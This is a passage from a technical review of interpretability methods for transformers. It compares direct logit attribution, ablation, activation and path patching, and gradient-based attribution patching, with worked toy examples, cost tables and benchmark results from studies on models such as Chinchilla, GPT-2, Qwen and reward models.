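The researchers had considered using total effects to remove false positives, meaning components whose contributions are cancelled by later components, but the total effects varied too much from prompt to prompt. One head, L30 H26, had a median total effect of zero over 1,024 prompts but a considerable effect on some of them. Almost all 45 components also had negative total effects when the right answer was B. The researchers could not explain this, but suspected that other components were compensating for the patch. They kept all 45, so the final list reflects only direct effects.

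Patching all 45 components together worked better. When their outputs were taken from another question, Chinchilla recovered most of its usual accuracy and loss on that question's answer. This is good evidence that the shortlist carries most of the information about the right letter in the last steps of the computation. It doesn't show that all 45 are needed, because a smaller set might have done nearly as well. The list may also leave out the components that computed the answer. As Lieberum and colleagues explain, this kind of patching finds a cross-section of the circuit. Once the patched outputs contain the answer, it doesn't matter what produced it on the other question.

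#### Sorting the heads

To learn what the 32 heads do, the researchers looked at where they attend. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, since a head can attend strongly to a position and still take very little from it. The heads fell into four rough groups:

- "Correct letter" heads attend from the last position to the letter of the right answer and copy it. They include L40 H62, the head with the largest direct effect.
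- "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- "Single letter" heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.
- "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens, and may strengthen information that is already there.

The boundaries between the groups aren't sharp, and the role of the amplification heads is a guess from their late position and attention patterns. Still, the heads attend to the letters themselves, which helped to rule out the explanation that the model attaches each letter to the text of its answer and then looks up the right text. Each letter comes before its answer in the prompt, so its position can't contain information about that answer. The heads probably receive the choice from elsewhere, which fits the role of L24 H18.

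Lieberum and colleagues then reduced the queries and keys that the correct letter heads use for the letters to three dimensions, which did not hurt performance on ordinary questions. This suggested that the heads might use a general feature, such as "the second item in the list". But when random capitals replaced A, B, C and D, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to use both an item's place in the list and the particular letters. On a synthetic test that required no factual knowledge, largely the same components were responsible, so the shortlist is not specific to the six MMLU topics.

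### Two examples from 2026

Recent studies don't always begin with direct logit attribution. Bhardia and colleagues started with activation patching to find the heads that compare numbers in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. They used 100 pairs of prompts with the two numbers swapped, so that the right answer changed from "Yes" to "No". On the "No" prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its output on the matching "Yes" prompt. A score of 1 meant the replacement fully restored the result for "Yes". Head 5 in layer 24 scored 0.37, head 7 in the same layer scored 0.20, and no other head scored above 0.08.

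Qwen2.5-3B has 576 heads but hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, too many to patch individually as carefully, so Bhardia and colleagues scored the neurons by direct logit attribution, using the difference between the "Yes" and "No" unembedding directions. The highest-scoring neuron, in layer 30, contributed 2.34 towards "Yes", while one in layer 31 contributed 2.23 towards "No". They then used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another, to find the heads that feed these neurons. Head 5 had the greatest effect on the "Yes" neuron and head 7 on the "No" neuron.

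The researchers conclude that the circuit splits into a branch for "Yes" and a branch for "No". Path patching partly supports this by connecting the neurons to heads already known to matter. But the neuron scores measure only what the neurons add directly to the logits, so ablating the two neurons would better test whether the answers depend on them. The approach also needs a few clearly important heads to start from. In Gemma 2 9B, the best head scored only 0.08 and the next 0.07, so the researchers did not run the neuron analysis on that model.

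Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, used direct logit attribution earlier in the process, to decide which part of a small model to examine. The task was to predict the rank of an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation. A curve has finitely many rational solutions if its rank is 0 and infinitely many if its rank is 1. Konda trained 50 two-layer transformers to distinguish these two ranks using 128 numbers for each curve. Most of the information in these numbers comes from counting the curve's solutions modulo different primes. The models were about 99% accurate.

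These models have one logit for each rank, so the logit difference works as it does in a language model. On average, the second layer's MLP contributed 3.2 times as much as the first layer's MLP and 7.5 times as much as a single attention head, ignoring signs. Activation patching gave a compatible result, in that second-layer patches had an effect only at the position used for the final prediction, so the relevant information was already there. Konda therefore concentrated on the 512 neurons of the second MLP in one representative model.

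The next ranking was less successful. Konda ordered the neurons by the size of their output weights towards the logit difference, without multiplying by their activations. The contributions of the top five neurons barely separated the two kinds of curve, with an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random curve of one kind above a random curve of the other) of at most 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. The top 20 reached 0.956. When Konda instead chose the 20 neurons whose activations differed most between the ranks and fitted a new classifier to them, the AUROC was 0.992. Refitting gives that classifier an advantage, but it can't explain why the top five did little better than chance.

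A large output weight doesn't show that a neuron helps distinguish the ranks, since the neuron may rarely fire or may fire equally on both kinds of curve. Multiplying the weight by the activation would fix the first problem but not the second, because a constant activation still produces a large contribution. A researcher can find the neurons that distinguish the ranks by comparing each neuron's average contribution on rank-0 curves with its average on rank-1 curves. For the 20 neurons with the most distinctive activations, the combined contribution towards rank 0 was 9.71 on rank-0 curves and 1.19 on rank-1 curves. The model therefore predicts rank 1 mainly through the lack of a push towards rank 0, which a single average over all curves would not show.

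Konda's patching results are also a reason for caution when sorting heads by attention. In one first-layer head, the input for the prime 11 received the most attention, about 10%, but patching it had little effect. The input for 31 received less than 1% of the head's attention but had the largest patching effect.

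## What do ablation and gradient methods measure, and what do they cost?

Ablation and patching measure a component's total effect, but each component needs its own run of the model. Gradient methods estimate the same effects for all components at once.

### Choosing the replacement

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with the zero vector. Direct logit attribution has the same baseline, so the two methods differ only in whether later components and the final scale can change in response. A component's output is rarely zero in normal operation, however. Later layers learned to work with a residual stream that contains the component's usual output, so removing that output can disrupt them even if it carried no information about the prompt.

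Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts, which keeps the part that is the same across prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt. If that prompt is chosen to contrast with the original, resample ablation is the same as activation patching. An average of several outputs may not resemble any of them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, mentions a common argument for using real outputs, which is that the component then only takes values it could actually produce.

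Optimal ablation uses a constant vector trained to do as little damage as possible. The vector is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the current one, and the remaining damage should mostly reflect the loss of that information. Mueller and colleagues used a version that takes less compute, fitting the vectors to minimise the model's loss on the task.

The choice of ablation can change which of two heads ranks higher. Suppose no later component uses either head's output, and "Mary" and "John" are the right answer equally often. The first head adds 4 to the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") when "Mary" is right and 2 when "John" is right. The second adds 3 and −3. On a prompt where "Mary" is right, zero ablation lowers the difference by 4 for the first head and 3 for the second. Mean ablation lowers it by 1 and 3, and swapping in the head's output from a "John"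 prompt lowers it by 2 and 6. Direct logit attribution, like zero ablation, ranks the first head higher, while the other two ablations rank the second higher.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured how much the choice of replacement matters in a network that models motion vision in fruit flies. The network has 604 classes of connection, few enough to test every one. Dhawan listed the 20 most important connections under each of three replacements (zero, mean and contrasting). On average, only 6.6 connections were on all three lists for one behaviour and 5.3 for another.

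Averages can also leak information. When Dhawan replaced connections with their average signal on the same movie, a search found 16 sets of about five connections that seemed to reproduce the network's behaviour. Only 3 of them contained any path from the light receptors to the output, so the averages must have supplied the answer. Using averages from other movies avoids this. The same problem occurs in a language model if all the prompts in the average have the same right answer.

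### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can go in either direction. Noising puts the contrasting value into the original run to test whether the component is necessary for the right answer. Denoising puts the original value into the contrasting run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore that answer.

Noising and denoising can disagree when components work together. Suppose two heads both copy the right name, and a later component needs only one of them. Noising either head alone does no harm, so that test misses both, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the later component needs both heads, noising either one does harm, but denoising just one doesn't restore the answer, so only noising identifies the heads.

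Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, considers sufficiency stronger evidence than necessity, since many changes can break an answer but few can restore it. His example uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and a contrasting prompt in which Mary gives the bag. He patches the residual stream at one position and layer at a time. In early layers, only patches at the second mention of a name restore the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last position, which shows that the information travels there.

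The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. Both of Nanda's prompts call for a name, so components that recognise this behave the same way on both, and patching them has no effect. Mueller and colleagues likewise point out that replacing a name with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random one. Direct logit attribution needs no second prompt, but its results similarly depend on which wrong answer is used for the logit difference.

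### Paths and edges

Path patching changes what one component passes to another without changing the sender's other connections. The researcher runs the original and contrasting prompts and saves all the outputs. They then recalculate the receiver's input, taking the sender's contribution from the contrasting run and everything else from the original run. Finally, they insert the receiver's new output into the original run and recompute the later components.

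In the toy model from the earlier sections, head B adds 2 to the output and head E, which reads B, subtracts 1.5. Replacing B's output with zero in E's input alone makes E write 0, which raises the model's output from 2.5 to 4. Making the same replacement in the final stream alone lowers the output from 2.5 to 0.5. The drops along the two paths are therefore −1.5 and 2, and their sum, 0.5, equals the drop when B is ablated completely.

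If the receiver is the unembedding, path patching with a frozen normalization scale gives a component's direct effect on the logits. Direct logit attribution already computes this effect with dot products, so path patching is mainly useful for measuring the connections between components.

ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, automates the search for such connections. It starts at the output and works backwards, patching one edge at a time and deleting the edge if the model's predictions barely change. This is slow because models have so many edges. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) counts 32,491 in GPT-2 small and 179,749 in Qwen2.5 0.5B. Another approach trains a mask, a set of weights that determine how much of each edge to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. The mask accounts for edges that matter only in combination, but training it uses a lot of memory.

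### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a linear approximation. Let L(c) be the logit difference as a function of one component's output c, with all later components free to react. Patching in another value c′ has the total effect L(c′) − L(c). If L were a straight line between the two values, its slope at c would be enough to calculate this effect:

L(c′) − L(c) ≈ (c′ − c) · ∇L(c)

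The gradient ∇L(c) contains the slope for each coordinate of c. The estimate multiplies the change in each coordinate by its slope and sums the products.

Two forward passes and one backward pass cover all the components. The forward passes, one on each prompt, give c and c′, and the backward pass gives the gradient with respect to every component's output.

With a zero baseline, c′ is the zero vector, so the estimated drop is c · ∇L(c), the activation times the gradient. This version needs no contrasting prompt.

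The direction of patching matters here too. Nanda takes the gradient on the contrasting prompt and estimates the effect of inserting the original values. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) takes it on the original prompt and estimates the effect of inserting the contrasting values. It also averages the absolute values of the estimates, so a component with opposite effects on different prompts still ranks high. This loses the sign, which would show whether the component helps or hurts the right answer.

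### The direct contribution as a blocked gradient

The gradient adds up all the routes from a component to the answer:

∇L(c) = w/σ + routes through later components + route through the final scale

The term w/σ is the direct route, where w is the unembedding direction with the gain included and σ is the final divisor. Treating the later components' outputs and σ as constants during the backward pass removes the other two terms. Activation times gradient is then

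c · w/σ

Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct contribution to the logits. It is the same calculation as activation times gradient, with every route through later components blocked. Blocking those routes also removes the approximation error, because the remaining path is linear.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) separates the routes by scoring each edge as the change in the sender's output times the gradient at the receiver's input. In the toy model with a zero baseline, the edge from B to E scores 2 × (−0.75) = −1.5 and the edge from B to the output scores 2. With a frozen scale, the scores of the edges into the output are the components' direct contributions, so EAP includes direct logit attribution as a special case.

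### The toy model under all three methods

In the toy model, head A writes 3 to the second coordinate. MLP M reads that value and writes max(0, 3 − 1) = 2 to the first coordinate. The output is the first coordinate of the final stream. The table compares the three methods, all with a zero baseline.

| Component | Direct contribution | Drop when ablated | Activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
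| Head A | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Head B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head E | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| MLP M | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

Nothing reads E or M, so their whole effect is direct and the methods agree.

B adds 2 directly, but E cancels 1.5 of it. Without B, E has nothing to cancel, so the output falls by only 0.5. The gradient gives the exact answer because E's response is linear. Each unit that B writes raises the output by 1 directly and makes E lower it by 0.75.

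A affects the output only through M. Ablating A reduces M's input from 3 to 0, so M writes 0 and the output falls by 2. The gradient predicts a drop of 3 because it extends M's slope of 1 at input 3 down to input 0, where M would write −1. M actually writes 0 for any input below 1.

Taking the gradient with A's output at zero gives an even worse result. M is off there, so its slope is 0 and A would get a score of 0 despite its effect of 2.

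Only the direct contributions sum to the model's output. The other two columns count what M does with A's output twice, once in A's score and once in M's. Nanda notes that attribution patching scores can be added within a layer, for example to score all its heads together, but not across layers.

### Two ways to miss a component

For screening, Kramár and colleagues worry more about components that the estimate wrongly ranks low (false negatives) than about those it wrongly ranks high (false positives). A researcher can patch the top-ranked components exactly and discard the false positives, but finding the false negatives would require patching all the others. Kramár and colleagues traced the false negatives to two main causes.

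Gradient methods can underestimate the effect of patching when attention is saturated. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its token follows an S-shaped curve as its attention score changes, and the curve is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the token's score leads the rest by 6, for a weight of 0.998, and patching lowers the score by 8. The weight then falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88, but the slope at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.02.

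To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and use gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. When an earlier head influences the answer by changing a later head's attention, the estimate for the earlier head's output still relies on the plain gradient.

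The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the cancellation, the estimate shows the head's large direct effect. Direct logit attribution is the extreme case, equivalent to blocking every later layer at once.

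Kramár and colleagues call the version with both changes AtP*. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative except AtP*. GradDrop was less useful for averages over many prompts because the cancellation tended to differ between prompts.

They also developed a check for components that the ranking missed. It sets aside the top-ranked components, patches random subsets of the rest, and compares the results for subsets with and without each component. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any missed component.

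### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients reduces the error by averaging the slope along the straight path from c to c′. For head A in the toy model, M's slope is 1 as A's output falls from 3 to 1, then 0 as it falls from 1 to 0. The average slope is two thirds, and multiplying it by the total change of 3 gives the correct drop of 2. With five evenly spaced samples, the estimate is 1.8.

Doing this separately for each component is inefficient, because ten samples take ten forward and ten backward passes, while a single patched run gives the exact effect. Zhang and Wang estimate 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B and call the method infeasible at that scale, but exact patching needs less than a tenth of the computation.

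Practical versions change many activations at once. The benchmark's version, EAP-IG-inputs, shifts the embeddings from one prompt to the other in five steps and calculates gradients for all edges at each step. This takes little compute, but it no longer estimates the effect of changing one component while the original prompt stays fixed.

### What each method costs

Chinchilla, which has 5,200 heads and MLPs, illustrates how the methods differ in compute. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, which gives the following totals for one original prompt.

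| Method | Passes | Cost in forward passes | Contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 1 forward | 1 | no |
| Activation times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 | no |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 | yes |
| Zero ablation | 1 forward, 5,200 ablated | 5,201 | no |
| Activation patching | 2 forward, 5,200 patched | 5,202 | yes |

Lieberum and colleagues' screen used 128 prompts. For that many prompts, direct logit attribution takes 128 forward passes, attribution patching takes the equivalent of 512, and patching every component takes about 666,000. Patching only their 45 shortlisted components on the same number of prompts would take 5,760. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer. For Chinchilla's 80 layers, this is equivalent to 160 extra forward passes per prompt, still far fewer than patching every component requires.

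A patched run can start from the layer of the patch because nothing before it changes, which saves about half the computation on average across layers. The gap between patching and gradient methods widens again with finer components. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, Nanda estimates that attribution patching is 30,000 times faster than patching every head at each of 100 positions. Patching each head at all positions together would reduce the speedup to 300 times. Neurons are the extreme case, as Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

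Memory can matter as much as time, because a backward pass needs the activations from every layer and position, which the software has to store or recalculate. At two bytes each, those 2.7 billion neuron activations alone take 5.4 gigabytes. Direct logit attribution can compute the dot product as soon as a component has run, keep that one number and discard the output vector, then divide all the scores by σ at the end. It also works in software that can't compute gradients.

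Contrasting prompts take researchers time to write. The two prompts should differ in one respect and have different right answers. They should usually also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Such pairs are easy to write with names but harder with open-ended text.

Measured times depend heavily on the software. In *reward-lens*, scoring the components of an 8-billion-parameter reward model by dot products took about 10 seconds per pair of responses on one A100 GPU. Patching the model's 64 attention layers and MLPs took about 30 minutes, 180 times as long. Each patch took about 28 seconds, almost three times as long as scoring all the components. A patched run shouldn't need more computation than an ordinary one, so much of the gap seems to come from the implementation. Zhang and Wang's attribution patching took 3.1 seconds per prompt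 for Pythia-2.8B, on a different GPU.

### How accurate are the gradients?

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The Kendall rank correlation between their rankings of heads ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. Ignoring ties, attribution patching ordered between 68% and 86% of pairs of heads the same way as exact patching. The correlation was lowest for Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John sentences and highest for Gemma 2 2B on factual prompts. It was 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B on the Mary-and-John sentences.

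Attribution patching identified the most important heads more reliably than its overall correlation suggests. For GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentences, the correlation was 0.57, but the method found 8 of the top 10 heads and 19 of the top 20. Many of the errors are probably among heads with little effect, which are hard to rank by any method.

Some gradient estimates are still seriously wrong. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11), which detects repeated names, had an effect of 0.77 under exact patching and ranked 7th. Its gradient estimate was 0.17, which ranked it 27th, so a shortlist of 20 would have left it out. Direct logit attribution would do no better, because heads of this kind act at the second mention of a name, and their output there has no direct path to the prediction.

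The median error depends heavily on the type of component. It was 4–7% for attention heads and 4–6% for neurons measured after their activation function, but 33–35% for neurons measured before that function and 46% for whole MLP outputs in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Nanda had warned that the approximation works for small pieces of the model and fails for large ones. A ranking of both heads and whole MLPs therefore includes some fairly accurate numbers and some very rough ones.

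#### Correcting the estimates

To reduce these errors, Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = c′ − c and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, the estimate becomes

δ · ∇L(c) + ½ δᵀHδ

The added term accounts for how the slope changes along the patch. A second backward pass can compute Hδ without building the matrix H. The correction reduced the median error for heads to about 1% and moved L4H11 up to 12th place. It hardly changed the overall rank correlations, though, with GPT-2 small's going from 0.568 to 0.567.

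A single correction can also overshoot. For Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John sentences, it raised the error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one brought the error down to 18%. A single correction also works poorly under deep saturation. In the attention example above, it raises the predicted drop from 0.02 to only 0.10, while the true drop is 0.88. In the toy model it has no effect, because M's response is made of straight lines, with no curvature at A's actual output.

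The compute required depends on how the products are calculated. Zhang and Wang handle all the components of Pythia-410M together in 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching. But a joint product also includes interactions between components, which don't occur when components are patched one at a time. Excluding these interactions requires a separate product for each component, and each product takes more compute than an exact patched run.

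Exact measurements can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors on a prompt tend to have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, take the median error and add it to the estimates for the rest. In Gemma 2 9B, this made the average error 17–26% lower than using the same computation to check the largest estimates. A component's error also tends to recur across prompts for the same task. Learning these errors from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual prompts, but this saves computation overall only when a study uses at least a few thousand prompts.

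#### Gradient size and mismatched baselines

A gradient by itself is a weaker guide than attribution patching. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers and ranked each model's 20 components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to the component's weights. The rank correlation between gradient size and the drop in accuracy under mean ablation was 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting, and it was negative in one of the ten sorting models.

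Ye's score measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights, and it tended to be larger in early layers whether or not the components there mattered. This result is weak evidence about attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient with respect to an activation by the change in that activation.

In that study's sorting models, removing one of the overrated components lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points, which Ye describes as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. Part of the difference comes from removing several components at once, but the components also seem to compensate for one another's removal. If so, their high gradient scores were partly right, and ablating them one at a time understated their importance.

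In Dhawan's results, the agreement between edge attribution patching and ablation depended heavily on whether they used the same baseline. When patching used the same mean replacement as the ablations, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ablation results. With a zero baseline, the correlation with the same ablations was only 0.13. The zero-baseline scores were still good at picking out the most important connections. A randomly chosen top-20 connection scored above a randomly chosen connection outside the top 20 in 93% of cases with the zero baseline and 97% with the matched one.

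These numbers come from a model of fly vision with 604 classes of connection, so they may not carry over to language models. The comparison still applies to direct logit attribution, whose baseline is also zero. If its ranking disagrees with that of a patching experiment, the different baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Scoring each component's output on both prompts and subtracting one score from the other would remove that part.

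### Results on the MIB benchmark

The studies above judge a method by how well it predicts the effect of changing one component. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests whether the top-scoring edges form a working circuit. They keep a chosen share of the edges, replace the signals on all the others with values from a contrasting prompt, and calculate how much of the model's behaviour survives:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

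Here m is the logit difference. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes, and the score is the area between the resulting curve and f = 1. A score of zero means that circuits of every size behave like the full model. The table gives their results for the Mary-and-John task.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 |
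| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Exact patching has the best result for GPT-2 small and one of the worst for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was slow, which may partly explain the Qwen result. They also point out that the effects of replacing edges one at a time may not fully predict the effect of replacing many together. So measuring each edge exactly doesn't guarantee a good circuit, and a faster estimate can produce a better one.

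The poor results for whole components are probably due in part to the rules, which count including a component as including all its outgoing edges. Circuits built from whole components therefore reach the edge limit quickly.

The benchmark has no entry for direct logit attribution. The most similar method it includes is information flow routes, which keeps an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input, without testing what happens when the edge is removed. It usually did better than choosing edges at random but scored well below the best gradient methods. Direct logit attribution alone could not do well on this benchmark, because it only scores edges that lead into the output.

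Later work has improved the gradient methods further. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several gradient methods and a trained mask, which gave the best results on a second measure that rewards circuits for favouring the right answer. Another team matched or beat the earlier methods on most tasks by removing edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data. Their method did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients on inputs (lower is better). Zhang and Wang's five-step correction beat both standard edge attribution and the integrated-gradient version in five of the six settings they tested.

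### What dot products still offer

Attribution patching takes about four times as much compute as direct logit attribution, but this difference is small compared with the compute needed to patch every component. It also estimates a component's total effect, which is usually what a researcher wants to know. If contrasting prompts and gradients are available, saving compute is a weak reason to rely on direct logit attribution alone.

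Accuracy is a better reason to include dot products. Gradients are least reliable for whole MLPs, while a dot product gives an MLP's direct effect exactly. Dot products can also find components that gradients miss because of cancellation. Kramár and colleagues examined the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected among the neurons of Pythia-12B. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, so a ranking by direct effect would have placed them higher. The third had no direct effect, so dot products would have missed it too.

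Direct logit attribution and attribution patching also work well together. The forward passes for attribution patching already produce the outputs that direct logit attribution needs, so the direct scores require only extra dot products. If both methods use the same baseline, subtracting the direct score from the gradient score estimates a component's effect through later components and the final scale. In the toy model, this difference is 3 for head A, which acts only through M, and −1.5 for head B, whose effect E partly cancels.

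## How well does the ranking predict the effect of removing components?

A ranking by direct contribution is useful for screening if removing the top components changes the answer more than removing others. Some studies compare each component's score with the effect of patching or ablating it. Others remove the top components together and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random components. The ranking does much better on the group test. Removing the top group does far more damage than removing random groups, while the correlation between scores and individual effects ranges from about −0.45 in one study to 0.60 in another.

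Zhang and Wang's comparison of attribution patching with exact patching showed that a rank correlation over all components can understate how useful a ranking is. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) shows the same pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. The rank correlation was 0.60, but the two methods agreed on 19 of the top 20 heads and on 91% of the top 150. A moderate correlation therefore doesn't rule out a method for screening, though a negative correlation with different components at the top of each list is a much worse sign.

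### One component at a time

The most negative result comes from *reward-lens*, which studies two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. A reward model scores the quality of a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Each of the two models has 32 layers and therefore 64 components, counting each attention layer and each MLP as one.

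The test used pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. For each component, it replaced the outputs on the better response with those on the worse one and measured the change in the reward. The table gives the rank correlation between the absolute values of this change and of the component's direct contribution.

| Quality on which the responses differ | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
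|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Both helpfulness correlations and Skywork-Reward's correctness correlation are negative and statistically significant. On the helpfulness pair, Skywork-Reward's last three MLPs had the largest direct contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but almost no effect when patched. The largest patching effects came from the first layer's MLP (30.31), the second layer's MLP (11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09). On the correctness pair, three attention layers in the first half of the model had the largest patching effects.

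These correlations come from a single pair of responses for each quality. The significance tests treat the 64 components as the sample, so they don't show how the correlations would vary between pairs. The direct contributions seem stable across pairs, since the last MLP was among the top ten on at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of the three qualities in both models. Nobody has checked whether the patching effects are equally stable.

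Another difference is that the direct contribution uses a component's output only at the last token, whereas the patch replaces it at every token. Patching the first MLP therefore overwrites much of what the model has computed about every word in the response, which favours early layers. The responses also contain different words and often differ in length, so the fiftieth token of one does not correspond to the fiftieth token of the other. Patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30.31, although the rewards of two responses in a helpfulness pair differ by only 6.4 on average. An effect that large suggests that the patch disrupted the model, rather than just making the better response look like the worse one.

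The paper attributes the weak effects of late MLPs to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the patched component. That can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no component runs after it and only the final normalisation can respond. This MLP may write much the same output for both responses, so that swapping the outputs changes little, or the swap may not line up the last tokens of the two responses.

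The ArmoRM figures may also describe something different from the model's actual reward. The model predicts 19 ratings and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, but the library by default uses the plain average of the 19 directions. The study is good evidence that the two methods can produce completely different lists, but weak evidence about how closely they usually agree.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found a positive relationship between the scores and the effects of removal in a test with better-matched measurements. Oskin trained a language model with GPT-2 small's architecture and divided it into 36,864 neurons and 9,216 attention channels. An attention channel is one of the 64 coordinates of a head's value vectors and, like a neuron, has a fixed output direction. The scores use a frozen scale and subtract the average over the vocabulary.

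When Oskin deleted single components, those with higher scores tended to cause a larger drop in the token's logit. The drop was about a third of a logit for components that supplied less than 5% of the total push towards the token, about 0.8 for those that supplied 5–15%, and more than 2 for those above 15%. The correlation between a component's share and the drop was 0.60. However, the deleted components seem to have been chosen from the strongest contributors to each prediction. If so, the test shows that the scores order the top of the list fairly well, but not whether the list is missing important components.

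### Removing the top of the list

Oskin also removed components in groups, using predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%. Each test set the highest-scoring components to zero at the position of the prediction and checked whether the model's top token changed. Removing the top 128, about 0.3% of the model, changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random components changed at most 5%. For the median prediction, removing the top 13 was enough to change the top token. Replacing components with averages or outputs from other prompts, instead of zeros, changed the proportion of altered predictions by no more than seven percentage points.

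Twelve models from other developers, ranging from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B, gave similar results. Counted this way, they have between 46,080 and 630,784 components. The median prediction changed after removing between 8 and 64 of the top-ranked components, depending on the model. Removing components at random changed fewer than 5% of predictions until more than a hundred were removed.

Beating random selection is a weak test of the ranking, though, because a randomly chosen component usually contributes very little. The top-ranked components directly raise the predicted token's logit, so removing them should lower it unless the rest of the model compensates.

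#### How far the logit falls

The scores also predict the size of the drop, which should equal the sum of the removed contributions if nothing else in the model changes. In Oskin's model, removing the top 4 components lowered the logit by 42% of that sum, removing the top 16 lowered it by 50%, and removing the top 64 lowered it by 47%. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair by the remaining components.

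Losing half of the predicted effect changes the ranking only if some components lose a larger share than others, which seems to be the case. The later half of the layers has about twice the total direct contribution of the earlier half, but removing its top 16 components changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the top 16 in the earlier half. The scores therefore overrate late layers in this model, although Oskin did not find the same pattern in all of the other twelve models.

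The drop in a single logit can be misleading. Removing components usually shrinks the final stream, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the logits change together. Oskin therefore recommends measuring the margin, which is the target's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. The logit and the margin typically changed in opposite directions in only 3% of cases in Oskin's own model, but in 39% of cases in GPT-2, where the ratio of the measured drop to the predicted drop was also negative. The 42–50% figures therefore describe one model in which the raw logit works well, and they may not apply to others.

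#### Signed scores, absolute scores and activations

Oskin compared three ways of choosing components to remove: by signed contribution, absolute contribution and activation size. The comparison uses specificity, which is the drop in the target's logit divided by the average absolute change in all the other logits. A high value means the removal affected the target much more than the rest of the vocabulary.

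| Ranking | Top 4 removed | Top 16 removed | Top 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Activation size | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Ranking by absolute contribution does poorly partly because the list includes components that contribute negatively to the target's logit. Removing them tends to raise that logit, which offsets the drop from removing the others. Comparing the signed ranking with the ranking by activation size is more informative, because both lists contain components that are strongly active on the prompt. The signed ranking's higher specificity therefore suggests that the dot product adds useful information.

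#### Finding retrieval heads

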